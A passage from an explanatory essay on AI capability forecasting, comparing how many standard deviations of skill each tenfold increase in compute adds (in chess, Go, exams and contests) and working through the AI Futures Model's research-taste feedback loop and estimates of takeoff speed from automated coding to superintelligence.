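These limits are no more certain than the conversion from compute to IQ points. At 100 points per OOM, reaching an IQ of 1000 takes 9 OOMs, which better chips and algorithms alone could supply under the same assumptions. At 25 points per OOM it takes 36 OOMs, and at 15, the rate at which language models gained on exams, it takes 60.

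## The cases in one unit, and skill beyond the best human

In SDs per OOM, the estimates for games, exams, contests and brains range from 0.3 to 6, a factor of twenty.

| Case | Kind of compute | Human population | SD per OOM | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1957–2019 | Search speed, while software also improved | Players from beginner to champion | 0.8 | Elo slope measured, size of an SD guessed |
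| Chess, faster hardware alone | Search speed | The same | 0.3–0.7 | Elo gain measured or estimated, size of an SD guessed |
| Go, since 1990 | Speed of the computer used in play | Ranked players | 0.3–0.8 | Elo slope measured, size of an SD guessed |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | Training | 100,000 to 1 million players | 2–4 | Converted from one training curve, then lowered by judgement |
| Exams | Effective training compute | People who sat the exams | about 1 | Scores measured, compute guessed |
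| Programming contests | RL training | Codeforces participants | about 1 | Percentiles measured, compute partly guessed |
| Brains | Brain volume, in place of compute | General population | 3–6 | Correlation measured, then extrapolated to a tenfold larger brain |

Hex, Connect Four and Pentago are missing from the table because nobody rated a human population alongside the agents.

The figure for Go since 1990 comes from Thompson and colleagues, who fitted a line to 104 observations of Go programs, as they had done for chess. A tenfold increase in computing speed was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points, almost the same as the 242 in chess, though the line accounts for only 49% of the variation in ratings. At Grace's 300 points per SD, that gain is 0.8 SDs. Greenblatt's reading of AlphaGo Zero's training curve implies about 840 points per SD, which would make the gain 0.3 SDs.

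### Why the figures differ

The two Go estimates differ severalfold, so the method alone can account for much of the spread. The regression counts the speed of the computer a program plays on and ignores the compute used to train it. AlphaGo Master was far stronger than AlphaGo Lee while playing on a twelfth as many chips, and results like that flatten the regression line. The difference between training and search compute may matter less when one experiment measures both. Jones found that in Hex, an OOM of search compute was worth about 0.85 OOMs of training compute.

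Better software raises the estimate for chess, because the regression attributes gains from software to hardware, but it lowers the gain per OOM on exams, where better methods count as additional effective compute. Fogelson and colleagues use growth rates of 4.1 times a year for training compute and 2.8 times for algorithms. At those rates, effective compute grows by 1.06 OOMs a year and raw compute by 0.61, so 1 SD per OOM of effective compute is about 1.7 SDs per OOM of raw compute, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 0.8 for chess.

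The human populations are also very different. LSAT candidates, Codeforces participants and the general public each have their own SD, and the chess figure isn't based on a measured population.

Chess programs also have little room to improve because they are close to perfect play, as the flattening of Stockfish 8's curve suggests. The people in the brain studies were far from such a limit.

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives most weight to exams and contests, because he expects automated AI research to continue the recent trend in machine learning, at least at first. He expects the returns to move closer to the brain figure once AI is well beyond human level, but he has no measurements to support that.

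### More skill, more copies and more speed

For each tenfold increase in effective compute, Greenblatt assumes that a developer can run three times as many copies of an AI system at 1.25 times the speed. Each copy also becomes more skilled, which he models as either a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals or a gain of 1.2 standard deviations.

Greenblatt is estimating the effect of better algorithms, not of more chips, so his estimate does not count the same compute twice. If the tenfold increase in training compute came from more chips, a developer would normally build a model about three times larger, and the same computers could run only a third as many copies. But some algorithmic discoveries make a model faster or reduce the compute it needs without making it more capable, and researchers will come across them even while looking for ways to increase skill. He guesses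 that ignoring these efficiency improvements and concentrating on skill would raise the gain only to 1.3 or 1.4 SDs per OOM.

He also has practical reasons for expecting more copies. Some work divides easily among many workers and benefits less from extra intelligence. Shorter training runs let a company produce more generations of models in a year, which favours smaller, faster models.

Greenblatt's estimate of 1.2 SDs applies after AI systems have fully automated AI research, which he defines as the point where removing all but five or ten of the human researchers would slow progress by less than 5%. It therefore shouldn't be applied to a company that only buys more chips. He thinks the gain at today's level of capability is probably substantially lower, and he is sympathetic to a lower figure even after automation.

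### Six OOMs, calculated both ways

Greenblatt's median forecast for the first year after full automation is six OOMs of effective compute. He supposes a company starts with 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed, the equivalent of a million researchers. Six OOMs multiply the number of copies by 3^6, or 729, and the speed by 1.25^6, or 3.8. He rounds these to 1,000 and 4, which gives 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, the equivalent of 4 billion researchers. Without rounding, the total would be 2.8 billion.

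Suppose each copy starts as good as the tenth-best person in a profession of 2 million, 4.4 SDs above the median. In the rank model, six OOMs improve its position by a factor of 20^6, or 64 million. In the SD model, they add 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 SDs.

To extend the ranking beyond first place, Greenblatt imagines many Earths, each with its own 2 million professionals, and picks the best person from all of them. The table shows how many Earths it would take to find someone as good as the AI.

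| OOMs gained | Rank model: SDs above median | Rank model: Earths | SD model: SDs above median | SD model: Earths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | tenth-best on one | 4.4 | tenth-best on one |
| 1 | 5.0 | 2 | 5.6 | 50 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 40 | 6.8 | 110,000 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 800 | 8.0 | 900 million |
| 6 | 7.4 | 6.4 million | 11.6 | 3 × 10^24 |

The rank model adds only 3 SDs over the six OOMs and ends 2.5 SDs above the best person on one Earth, while the SD model ends 6.7 SDs above that person. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably reaches its limit around 7 to 9 SDs above the median, at least without aggressive genetic engineering. The rank model therefore ends at a level a person might conceivably reach, and the SD model ends beyond that level.

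### How the tail produces the gap

In a normal distribution, the share of people more than z SDs above the average is, for large z, approximately

share above z ≈ e^(−z²/2) / (z × √(2π))

Because z is squared, each further SD reduces the share by a larger factor than the last, so a constant 20-fold improvement in rank adds fewer SDs each time. A system that starts level with the tenth-best person gains 0.61 SDs from the first OOM and 0.41 from the sixth. In the SD model, where each OOM adds 1.2 SDs, the same system's rank improves about 500-fold with the first OOM and about 600,000-fold with the sixth. The two models give the same gain only from a starting point about 1.5 SDs above the median, where adding 1.2 SDs improves rank 20-fold.

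If human skill had an exponential tail instead, each equal gain in skill would cut the share of better people by the same factor. A constant gain in skill would then also be a constant improvement in rank, and the two models could be the same. The difference between 3 and 7.2 SDs therefore depends on whether the bell curve still holds above the best human. Codeforces ratings already deviate from the bell curve within the human range.

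Counting Earths also doesn't show whether the lead is small or vast. The best person from 20 Earths would be better than the best person from one other Earth in 20 cases out of 21, however skill is distributed. This follows from the same reasoning as the random-draw model that Jones credits to Christiano.

### Ranks near the top, SDs above it

Greenblatt prefers SDs overall, but thinks ranks may be more accurate around the level of the best humans, because AI took longer to pass through the top of the human range than a constant gain in SDs would predict. Going from 2 SDs above the median to first place among 2 million takes 3.6 OOMs in the rank model and 2.4 in the SD model.

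For a system that starts in tenth place, measuring the climb to first place in ranks rather than SDs makes little difference to how far it gets beyond the best person. It needs 0.8 OOMs to reach first place by ranks and 0.4 by SDs. Six OOMs in total would take it 6.3 SDs beyond the best person if ranks are used up to first place and SDs after that, or 6.7 if SDs are used throughout.

Greenblatt thinks the rank model predicts progress that is too slow above the human range, and he uses Go as his example. A Go program trained today with 10^25 operations might have 3 to 8 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first programs to beat the best human. He believes it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that perhaps no number of Earths would produce a player who could beat it.

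That counts against the rank model only if the program is towards the lower end of his range, or if its lead is far larger than the example requires. At 20-fold per OOM, 3 OOMs beyond the best human correspond to 8,000 Earths, 6.9 OOMs to a billion, and 8 OOMs to 26 billion. Nobody can arrange the match. The closest evidence is Shin Jin-seo's games against KataGo with two handicap stones, which concern only the best player on this Earth.

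Neither model has any data on skill beyond the best human. Methods of comparing AI with people also tend to stop at or below that level. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose rating a system in each of ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, by the share of a human sample it outperforms. The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. Their example of a very strong system reaches the 99th percentile in every faculty. They considered requiring it to match the best person in the sample, but decided against it because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

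Even within the human range, one rank factor may not suit every ability. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* starts from the assumption that each level on its scales divides the number of people who succeed by ten. Checking this against estimated success rates for the world population gave factors of about 32 for the volume of material in a task, 5 for knowledge and roughly 1 for comprehension, which means that supposedly harder comprehension questions were hardly any harder for people. These factors depend on a language model's estimates.

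Progress could also slow down just past human level for a reason that neither model includes. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* (2026) points out that language models have so far learned largely from human writing, and that catching up is easier than leading. To go further, developers need more and better training data than people have written. They can generate it fairly easily in mathematics and programming, but in geology or urban planning they may need to do slow and expensive research. If so, rates of progress measured below the level of the best human would overestimate progress above it. Greenblatt expects the opposite.

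Greenblatt also suggests a way to extrapolate without converting compute into skill. Once AI has progressed from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best few, observers can use that gap, which he puts at about 3 SDs, as the unit for measuring further improvement. This unit would at least come from the relevant profession, but nobody can measure it until AI is nearly good enough to automate the research.

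### Steady in Elo, accelerating in odds

Progress looks different on different scales, even when everyone agrees on the results. The table follows a chess program that gains 242 Elo points per OOM, the historical slope, as it pulls away from an opponent that doesn't improve.

| OOMs gained | Elo lead | Ratio of expected scores | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 242 | 4 | 80% |
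| 2 | 484 | 16 | 94% |
| 3 | 726 | 65 | 98.5% |
| 4 | 968 | 263 | 99.6% |
| 6 | 1,452 | 4,270 | 99.98% |

The Elo column rises steadily, the odds column explodes and the score column flattens out. All three describe the same games.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* works out what this means for competition between AI developers. It compares frontier developers, who spend more on training every year, with developers on a fixed budget, who gain only from better chips and shared improvements in algorithms. The paper calls a metric "meek" if the gap between the two groups eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

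Any metric with an upper limit is meek, because both groups eventually approach the same ceiling. A metric with no upper limit, if its growth is reasonably regular, is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If one group's compute grows as a^t and the other's as b^t, the gap between the logarithms of their compute widens with time, while the gap between the logarithms of those logarithms approaches a constant, log(log b / log a). Elo ratings that rise by a fixed amount per OOM grow with the logarithm of compute, so the gap in ratings keeps widening.

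In the paper, effective compute grows about 3.8-fold a year on a fixed budget and 11.4-fold a year at the frontier. At a slope of 400 Elo points per OOM, the odds of winning are proportional to compute. If a fixed-budget system and a frontier system both start level with a human champion who never improves, then after one year the fixed-budget system beats the champion in 79% of games and the frontier system in 92%. After five years, both beat the champion in at least 99.8% of games, so their results against the champion are nearly the same. But the frontier system is then 954 Elo points ahead of the fixed-budget system and would win 99.6% of the games between them.

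Fogelson and colleagues make a similar comparison for long tasks. If a model fails at each step with probability ε, and failures are independent, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

n ≈ 0.69 / ε

The length of task a model can complete grows without limit as its accuracy per step approaches 100%. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% improves accuracy per step by less than one percentage point, but extends the task the model can complete half the time from 69 steps to about 690.

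The formula is harder to connect to compute. Under the scaling law the paper cites for language models, halving the error rate takes about 90 times more training compute, so six OOMs would reduce errors only about eightfold. At the paper's growth rate for frontier compute, task length would increase about 1.5-fold a year. In the METR trend the paper uses, task length doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. The simple theory therefore leaves much of the improvement unexplained, perhaps because it treats errors as independent and ignores reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

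The paper concludes that the right metric depends on what people want from the system. A software engineer who checks an AI's code after every few hours' worth of work wants high accuracy over that interval, and cheaper models will eventually be good enough for that. An engineer who wants to hand over the longest possible project will keep benefiting from the most capable models. In chess, a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat the champion gains nothing from a stronger program.

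The classification describes only the long run, so it doesn't rule out a gap that widens for years before it closes. It also doesn't cover rewards that depend only on which system comes first. If a government gives a contract to whichever system performs best, a tiny lead on a nearly saturated test can win the contract.

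## AI research skill and its feedback on progress

The calculations so far have taken growth in effective compute as given. But part of that growth comes from better algorithms, which researchers find. Once AI systems do the research, a more skilled system finds better algorithms sooner, so effective compute grows faster and the next system is more skilled again. The SD per OOM in AI research therefore affects both how much skill each OOM adds and how many OOMs developers gain each year.

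The most important skill in this loop is probably research taste, which is choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The forecaster Eli Lifland explains why in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026). Faster coding lets a company set up experiments more quickly, but it still has to run them on a limited number of chips. Lifland recalls that in his model, unlimited coding labour with today's taste speeds up research at most about 15-fold. Better taste makes every experiment more valuable, so a shortage of chips limits the gains from taste much less.

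### How the AI Futures Model treats taste

Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at AI Futures released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It follows a leading AI company through five milestones.

| Milestone | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all of the company's programmers |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human researcher in taste and automate AI research completely |
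| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Match the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The model mainly predicts research ability, and AI Futures describes its translation into general ability as very rough.

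A reader who had gone through the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) with its developers summarised its equations in the discussion below it. In the model, taste among human researchers is lognormal, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median researcher has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs higher, has a taste of 3.7 and so gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Each SD multiplies taste by 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.53.

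An AI system's taste rises by a fixed number of SDs, s, for each OOM of effective compute:

SDs above the median researcher = constant + s × log10(effective compute)

AI systems replace the researchers they surpass, and the company's overall taste is an average across its researchers. This average rises slowly while AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, then faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgement.

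Two more relations complete the loop:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

growth in software efficiency per year ∝ (software efficiency)^(1 − β) × research effort

Software efficiency is the part of effective compute that comes from better methods. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Raising software efficiency by one order of magnitude requires raising accumulated research effort by β orders of magnitude, so a higher β means slower progress.

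### The condition for acceleration

Suppose that AI has taken over all research, the company gets no more chips, and better coding no longer helps. Experiment throughput is then constant, and only better software raises effective compute. If each OOM of effective compute adds m OOMs of taste (or, equivalently, each doubling adds m doublings), taste is proportional to software efficiency to the power m. Putting this into the growth equation and dividing by software efficiency gives

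percentage growth rate of software efficiency ∝ (software efficiency)^(m − β)

If m is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. AI Futures calls this a taste-only singularity. If m is less than β, the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than taste improves, and progress slows.

The value of m follows from the slope in SDs. Since 3.1 SDs multiply taste by 3.7, one SD is worth log10(3.7)/3.1, or 0.18, OOMs of taste, so

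m = 0.18 × SD per OOM

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt assumes 1.2 SDs per OOM, which gives an m of 0.22. The slope of 4 from AlphaGo Zero's training curve gives 0.73.

In the AI Futures model, taste doubles whenever software efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(1/m), so each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the previous one. AI Futures reports in a footnote that each doubling takes 20% longer in its median case, and calculates this as 2^((0.315/0.248) − 1). The two numbers are unlabeled, but they fit the formula if β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. The slope is then about 1.35 SDs per OOM, slightly above Greenblatt's figure. Taste alone would accelerate progress at any slope above 1.72.

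The table applies the same β to other slopes. The last two columns cover the 6.2-SD gap between the best human researcher, placed at 3.1 SDs, and a superintelligent AI researcher. One unit of time is how long one OOM would take at the starting pace.

| SD per OOM | m | Length of each doubling of taste, compared with the previous one | OOMs needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 65% longer | 6.2 | 18 |
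| 1.2 | 0.22 | 35% longer | 5.2 | 9.6 |
| 1.35 (median case) | 0.25 | 20% longer | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| 1.72 | 0.315 | the same | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 9% shorter | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 33% shorter | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Raising the slope from 1 to 4 cuts the OOMs needed by a factor of four, but the time by a factor of about 23. The disagreement between the exam and Go estimates therefore matters far more for AI research than for a skill that doesn't feed back into progress.

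### Where the slope and β come from

Lifland told AXRP that his team estimated m in two parts. They took the difference between the median and the best researcher mostly from surveys, and the speed at which AI crosses that range from how fast it has crossed the human range in other fields. The second part rests on the same kind of evidence as the games and exams in earlier sections, so its closeness to Greenblatt's 1.2 isn't independent confirmation. As with lawyers and the LSAT, a slope measured on exams would be too low if company researchers vary less in skill than exam candidates.

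Lifland's team estimated β by running the model from about 2012 and choosing the value that matched the historical record, 0.315. At that value, multiplying cumulative research effort by about 2.1 is enough to raise software efficiency tenfold. AI Futures considers its estimate of how effectively research improves efficiency to be fairly aggressive.

The figure also depends on how fast software improved in the past, and Ho and colleagues' estimates of that varied widely. If software efficiency had improved half as fast for the same research effort, β would be 0.63, and acceleration would require 3.4 SDs per OOM. The measured slope would also rise, because the same gains in skill would have come from fewer OOMs. But it would less than double, because growth in raw compute would be unchanged.

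### Acceleration from more chips

Companies will probably keep buying chips, so progress can accelerate even when m is below β. If compute grows at a constant rate, the pace of software progress approaches

steady pace = (growth in throughput + m × growth in compute) / (β − m)

with everything on the right except m and β measured in OOMs a year. Suppose that compute grows by half an OOM a year and that throughput rises with compute to the power 0.65, the model's default exponent for experiment compute. With human researchers whose taste never improves, m is zero and software efficiency improves by about 1 OOM a year. With AI researchers at the median values, the pace more than doubles in the first year and approaches 6.7 OOMs a year, because β − m is only 0.067. The model also limits how good taste can get, so progress would slow before it reached that pace.

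This makes the condition less decisive than it first appears. According to the reader's summary, many of the model's simulations reach superintelligence quickly without a taste-only singularity. In others, the acceleration fades and the company needs more compute to reach it.

### What the model predicts

With Lifland's parameters, 38% of the simulations produce a taste-only singularity. In 17%, the acceleration is at least as strong as in the model behind *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. In that older model, each doubling of research speed took about two-thirds as long as the one before. With the new β, that rate of acceleration would correspond to roughly 4 SDs per OOM.

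AI Futures attributes most of the change to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, which it now bases on the history of AI in other fields. This evidence about how many standard deviations of skill a tenfold increase in compute adds moved the median case, assuming only taste improves, from strong acceleration to slight deceleration.

The forecasts below are for the time from an automated coder to superintelligence, as of December 2025.

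| | Model, with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | 5 years | 2 years |

Kokotajlo's overall median is 1.5 years, and both he and Lifland expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts. Lifland's main reasons are that the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and that companies with abundant AI labour could choose research that needs less compute. He thinks errors in the model would more likely mean a slower takeoff, but gives this less weight. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on when AI will reach the first milestones. He also doubted that the following year would bring much evidence about takeoff speed.

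The 2026 revisions mainly changed when takeoff starts. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. A later update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. In the podcast, published in August 2026 but recorded earlier, Lifland still gave a median of two years from an automated coder to superintelligence, with an 80th percentile of ten years or a little more.

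The time from an automated coder to superintelligence depends strongly on the taste slope, but several other uncertain parameters can also extend it beyond six and a half years. They include AI's taste when it automates coding, the rate of software progress in 2024, and how much research would slow down with a tenth of the experiment compute. The maximum speed-up from unlimited coding labour is especially uncertain, with a 90% range from 2-fold to 201-fold.

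### How much better is the best researcher?

The figure of 3.7 matters as much as the slope, because m depends on their product. If the researcher at the 99.9th percentile were only twice as good as the median, acceleration from taste alone would require 3.2 SDs per OOM. If that researcher were ten times as good, 1 SD per OOM would be enough.

If taste is lognormally distributed, each SD should multiply it by the same factor at every level. The developers checked this with a survey of 12 people about how much researchers differ. They compared the gain per SD between the 90th percentile and the top with the gain per SD between the median and the top. The median ratio was 1.01 if the answers referred to a population of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if they referred to 100, close to the predicted 1. The developers say to take the result "with a huge grain of salt". The survey also tests only the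 shape of the distribution over the upper half of the human range, and it records opinions about researchers rather than the results of their work.

A superintelligent AI researcher would be 9.3 SDs above the median, just beyond the point where Greenblatt expects human variation to end. If the same factor applied all the way up, its taste would be 3.7 cubed times the median researcher's, so each of its experiments would be worth about 51 of the median researcher's. The reader who summarised the model had no idea whether that was realistic, and no survey of human researchers could settle it. The developers replied that the model limits taste, so taste grows only approximately exponentially, and that the approximation is good around the human range.

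The way the model averages researchers' taste within a company is also doubtful. The reader argued that an average understates the contribution of the best researchers, since they set the direction for everyone else. The developers agreed that a different average might be better but said they had run out of time to change it. This matters mainly while people still do part of the research.

### Do experiments limit what taste can achieve?

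In the model, coding labour and experiment compute together determine throughput, and neither can fully replace the other. Taste multiplies that throughput without a similar limit, so a company whose taste improves tenfold gets ten times as much research effort from the same chips.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes the opposite. It uses the same kind of growth equation, with a β for ideas becoming harder to find, but its only input is experiment compute. Better researchers therefore have no effect on algorithmic progress, and there is no feedback loop however steep the slope in SDs. The paper makes this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, and doesn't present it as a finding about taste.

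The truth is probably somewhere in between. Choosing experiments well can't greatly reduce the compute needed for some of them, such as a test of whether a method still works at the largest scale. But a very capable researcher might find ways to run experiments with less compute, a possibility the reader notes the model may miss. Kokotajlo wants to look further at delays from steps that must happen in sequence, since the model treats experiment compute as the main bottleneck.

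METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate taste from software engineering. The reader likewise suggests that they may be two ends of one range, from large tasks to small ones. If so, there may be no clear stage at which AI has automated coding but still lacks taste.

### Taste can go out of date

Another commenter on the AI Futures post questioned whether taste is a general ability that rises with compute. The commenter described taste as a set of rules of thumb for predicting which experiments will be informative, which researchers learn by running experiments or indirectly from textbooks and colleagues. In this view, the old rules become less reliable as research moves into new areas, and researchers have to learn new ones.

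Reading every textbook would then give an AI system a good start, but to keep its taste up to date it would need new experimental results and the ability to learn a lot from each one. A fixed number of chips limits the supply of results, while faster progress makes old lessons outdated sooner. The effective value of m would therefore fall as progress accelerated. The size of this effect depends on how well taste carries over from one set of problems to the next, which the reader doesn't estimate.

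### Measuring the taste of AI models

Lifland told AXRP that nobody had publicly studied how quickly models' taste improves as they become more capable. But researchers have begun to compare models' taste with people's.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. For each question, four of the researchers scored the proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart.

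Other researchers' scores matched the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, just above what guessing could plausibly produce on so few pairs. None of the other models tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did clearly better than chance. Fable 5 scored only 48% when it reasoned briefly, so longer reasoning seems to have helped.

Some of the failures come from models giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

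Taste is hard to measure even in human researchers. Before the discussions, they agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time. The 77% figure applies to the clearer cases that Baig and colleagues selected. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Without a distribution of individual researchers' scores, the gap between 60% and 77% also can't be converted into SDs.

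*TastyBench* tests how well models predict which research approaches will succeed. It ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations, which avoids the problem of disagreement between judges, but fashionable topics and well-known authors also attract citations.

Proposing research may be easier for models than judging it. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post, reports a test in which judges compared a model's suggestion for the next step in a research project with a human's. They preferred Claude Opus 4.7's suggestion in 50% of cases and Claude Mythos's in 60%. A score of 50% here means that the model matched the human researcher, whereas in *TASTE* it means guessing. The account is second-hand, and the result depends on who the researchers were and how the judges chose. A commenter on the AI Futures post drew a similar conclusion from earlier studies, including one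 with more than 100 language-processing researchers. He thought that models from about a year earlier, with suitable tools or extra training, already had roughly the taste of a doctoral student at a top institution.

None of these results shows how much research skill improves with each tenfold increase in effective compute. Measuring this would require repeated tests of models whose effective compute is known, on a scale that also shows how individual researchers differ. *TASTE* covers models released over most of a year, but nearly all of them score too close to chance to show a trend.

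## From orders of magnitude to years: fast or slow takeoff

To convert skill per OOM into years, a forecaster also needs to know how many OOMs developers gain each year. Most estimates put the current rate a little above one. AI systems now do part of the research behind that rate, and the dispute over fast and slow takeoff is largely about how much they can increase it.

### How fast effective compute grows

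*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available estimates. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency vary more. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI found in 2024 that better pretraining methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year. Whitfill and colleagues counted every stage of building a model and estimated a 3.5-fold yearly gain, while Ho's 2026 estimate, which also covers every stage, is tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain depends on scale. The table combines each estimate with fivefold growth in training compute.

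| Estimate | Stages covered | Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models | Pretraining | 1.5× | 7.5× | 0.9 |
| Gundlach, largest models | Pretraining | 2.5× | 12.5× | 1.1 |
| Ho, 2024 | Pretraining | 3× | 15× | 1.2 |
| Whitfill, 2025 | All | 3.5× | 17.5× | 1.2 |
| Ho, 2026 | All | 10× | 50× | 1.7 |

Greenblatt's figure of about 15× a year, or 1.2 OOMs, is in the middle. Any crossing would take about twice as long at the first row's rate as at the last row's. Outsiders have had little reliable data on training compute since 2024, which makes the higher estimates hard to check.

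Training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. A company's biggest training run can grow faster than chip sales for a while if the company devotes a larger share of the world's chips to it, but not indefinitely. If training compute slowed to 2.5-fold growth a year while algorithms kept improving threefold, effective compute would grow by about 0.9 OOMs a year.

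### Crossing times

The table covers two gaps. The first, from the median professional to the best, is about 4.5 SDs. The second, from the best professional to a strongly superhuman system, is twice as wide, at 9 SDs, in line with AI Futures' definition of superintelligence. The growth rates are Greenblatt's figure for the present and his median forecast for the first year after AI fully automates AI research.

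| SD per OOM | Median to best, OOMs | At 1.2 OOMs a year | At 6 OOMs a year | Best to superhuman, OOMs | At 1.2 OOMs a year | At 6 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 years | 11 months | 11.3 | 9.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 1.2 | 3.8 | 3.1 years | 7.5 months | 7.5 | 6.3 years | 15 months |
| 4 | 1.1 | 11 months | 10 weeks | 2.3 | 1.9 years | 4.5 months |

Crossing the first gap takes from about 10 weeks to 4.7 years. The slope and the growth rate contribute equally to that range, since each varies fivefold. A slope of 0.8 with growth of six OOMs a year gives 11 months, and so does a slope of 4 with growth of 1.2 OOMs a year.

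A slope of about 1, which comes from exams and contests, has better evidence than a slope of 4, which comes from one Go program's training curve and probably makes progress look too fast. At a slope near 1, the second gap takes six years or more at today's pace and a little over a year at Greenblatt's. Most of the realistic disagreement therefore comes from the growth rate, although a steeper slope in research skill would also raise that rate.

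The second gap is defined as twice the first, and nobody has measured how fast skill rises with compute beyond the best human. If skill rose half as fast there, every time in the last two columns would double.

### Six OOMs in one year

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expects a year of fully automated research to deliver about five years of progress at the present rate. At 1.2 OOMs a year, that is six OOMs. He starts from 20,000 AI researchers working at 50 times human speed. He gets that speed by multiplying four guesses: 3 for working around the clock, 5 for thinking faster, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for adjusting how much compute each step gets or handing work to a cheaper, faster model. This gives 60, which he rounds down to 50.

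An equation that Greenblatt has used elsewhere gives an idea of how much labour six OOMs would take. In it, the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A threefold improvement in software each year is 0.48 OOMs, so gaining six OOMs in a year from software alone would require progress 12.6 times as fast. If research compute stayed the same, that would take about 100 times as much labour. A company with 5,000 researchers that added the equivalent of a million more would have about 200 times as much. This calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would be considerable after the first few OOMs.

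Greenblatt also measures progress by the 3-SD gap between a company's median employee and its best few researchers. If AI crossed that gap in two years at the normal pace of progress, five years' worth of progress would cover 2.5 such gaps, or 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 SDs he gets from six OOMs. But AI would already have been speeding up research as it approached full automation. If it crossed the gap in one calendar year at three times the normal pace, the gap would represent three years of normal progress, and five years' worth would cover only 1.7 gaps, or 5 SDs.

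Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden reach a similar range in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They ask how far automated researchers could get by improving software without additional chips. Their answer depends on the initial speed-up from automation, how much software improves with each doubling of cumulative research effort, and how far software is from its limits. They think there is about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress in that time. At Greenblatt's rates, three years of progress are 3.6 OOMs and 4.3 SDs, which falls short of the second gap, and ten years are 12 OOMs and 14.4 SDs, which exceeds it.

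### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

An earlier report by Davidson, written in 2023 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff differently. It uses the time between the point when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the point when it can automate nearly all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson's best guess was that reaching the second point would require 4 OOMs more effective training compute than reaching the first, though he thought anything from 1 to 8 was plausible.

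He then calculated how quickly developers would cover that distance.

| Calculation | Years |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple version | 8 |
| Human investment only, with bottlenecks | 12 |
| With AI automating part of the research and the economy | 5 |
| Median across uncertain inputs | 3 |

The simple version divides 4 OOMs by an average growth rate of 0.5 OOMs a year. Growth begins at 0.7 OOMs a year and falls to 0.4 once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. The median in the last row is lower than the best-guess result partly because the uncertain inputs are linked. If AI that can do all cognitive work turns out to be easy to train, the distance to it must also be short. The middle 80% of simulations gave results from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

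Effective compute has since grown much faster than the model assumed it would from human investment. At 1.2 OOMs a year, 4 OOMs take 3.3 years even if AI contributes nothing to the research.

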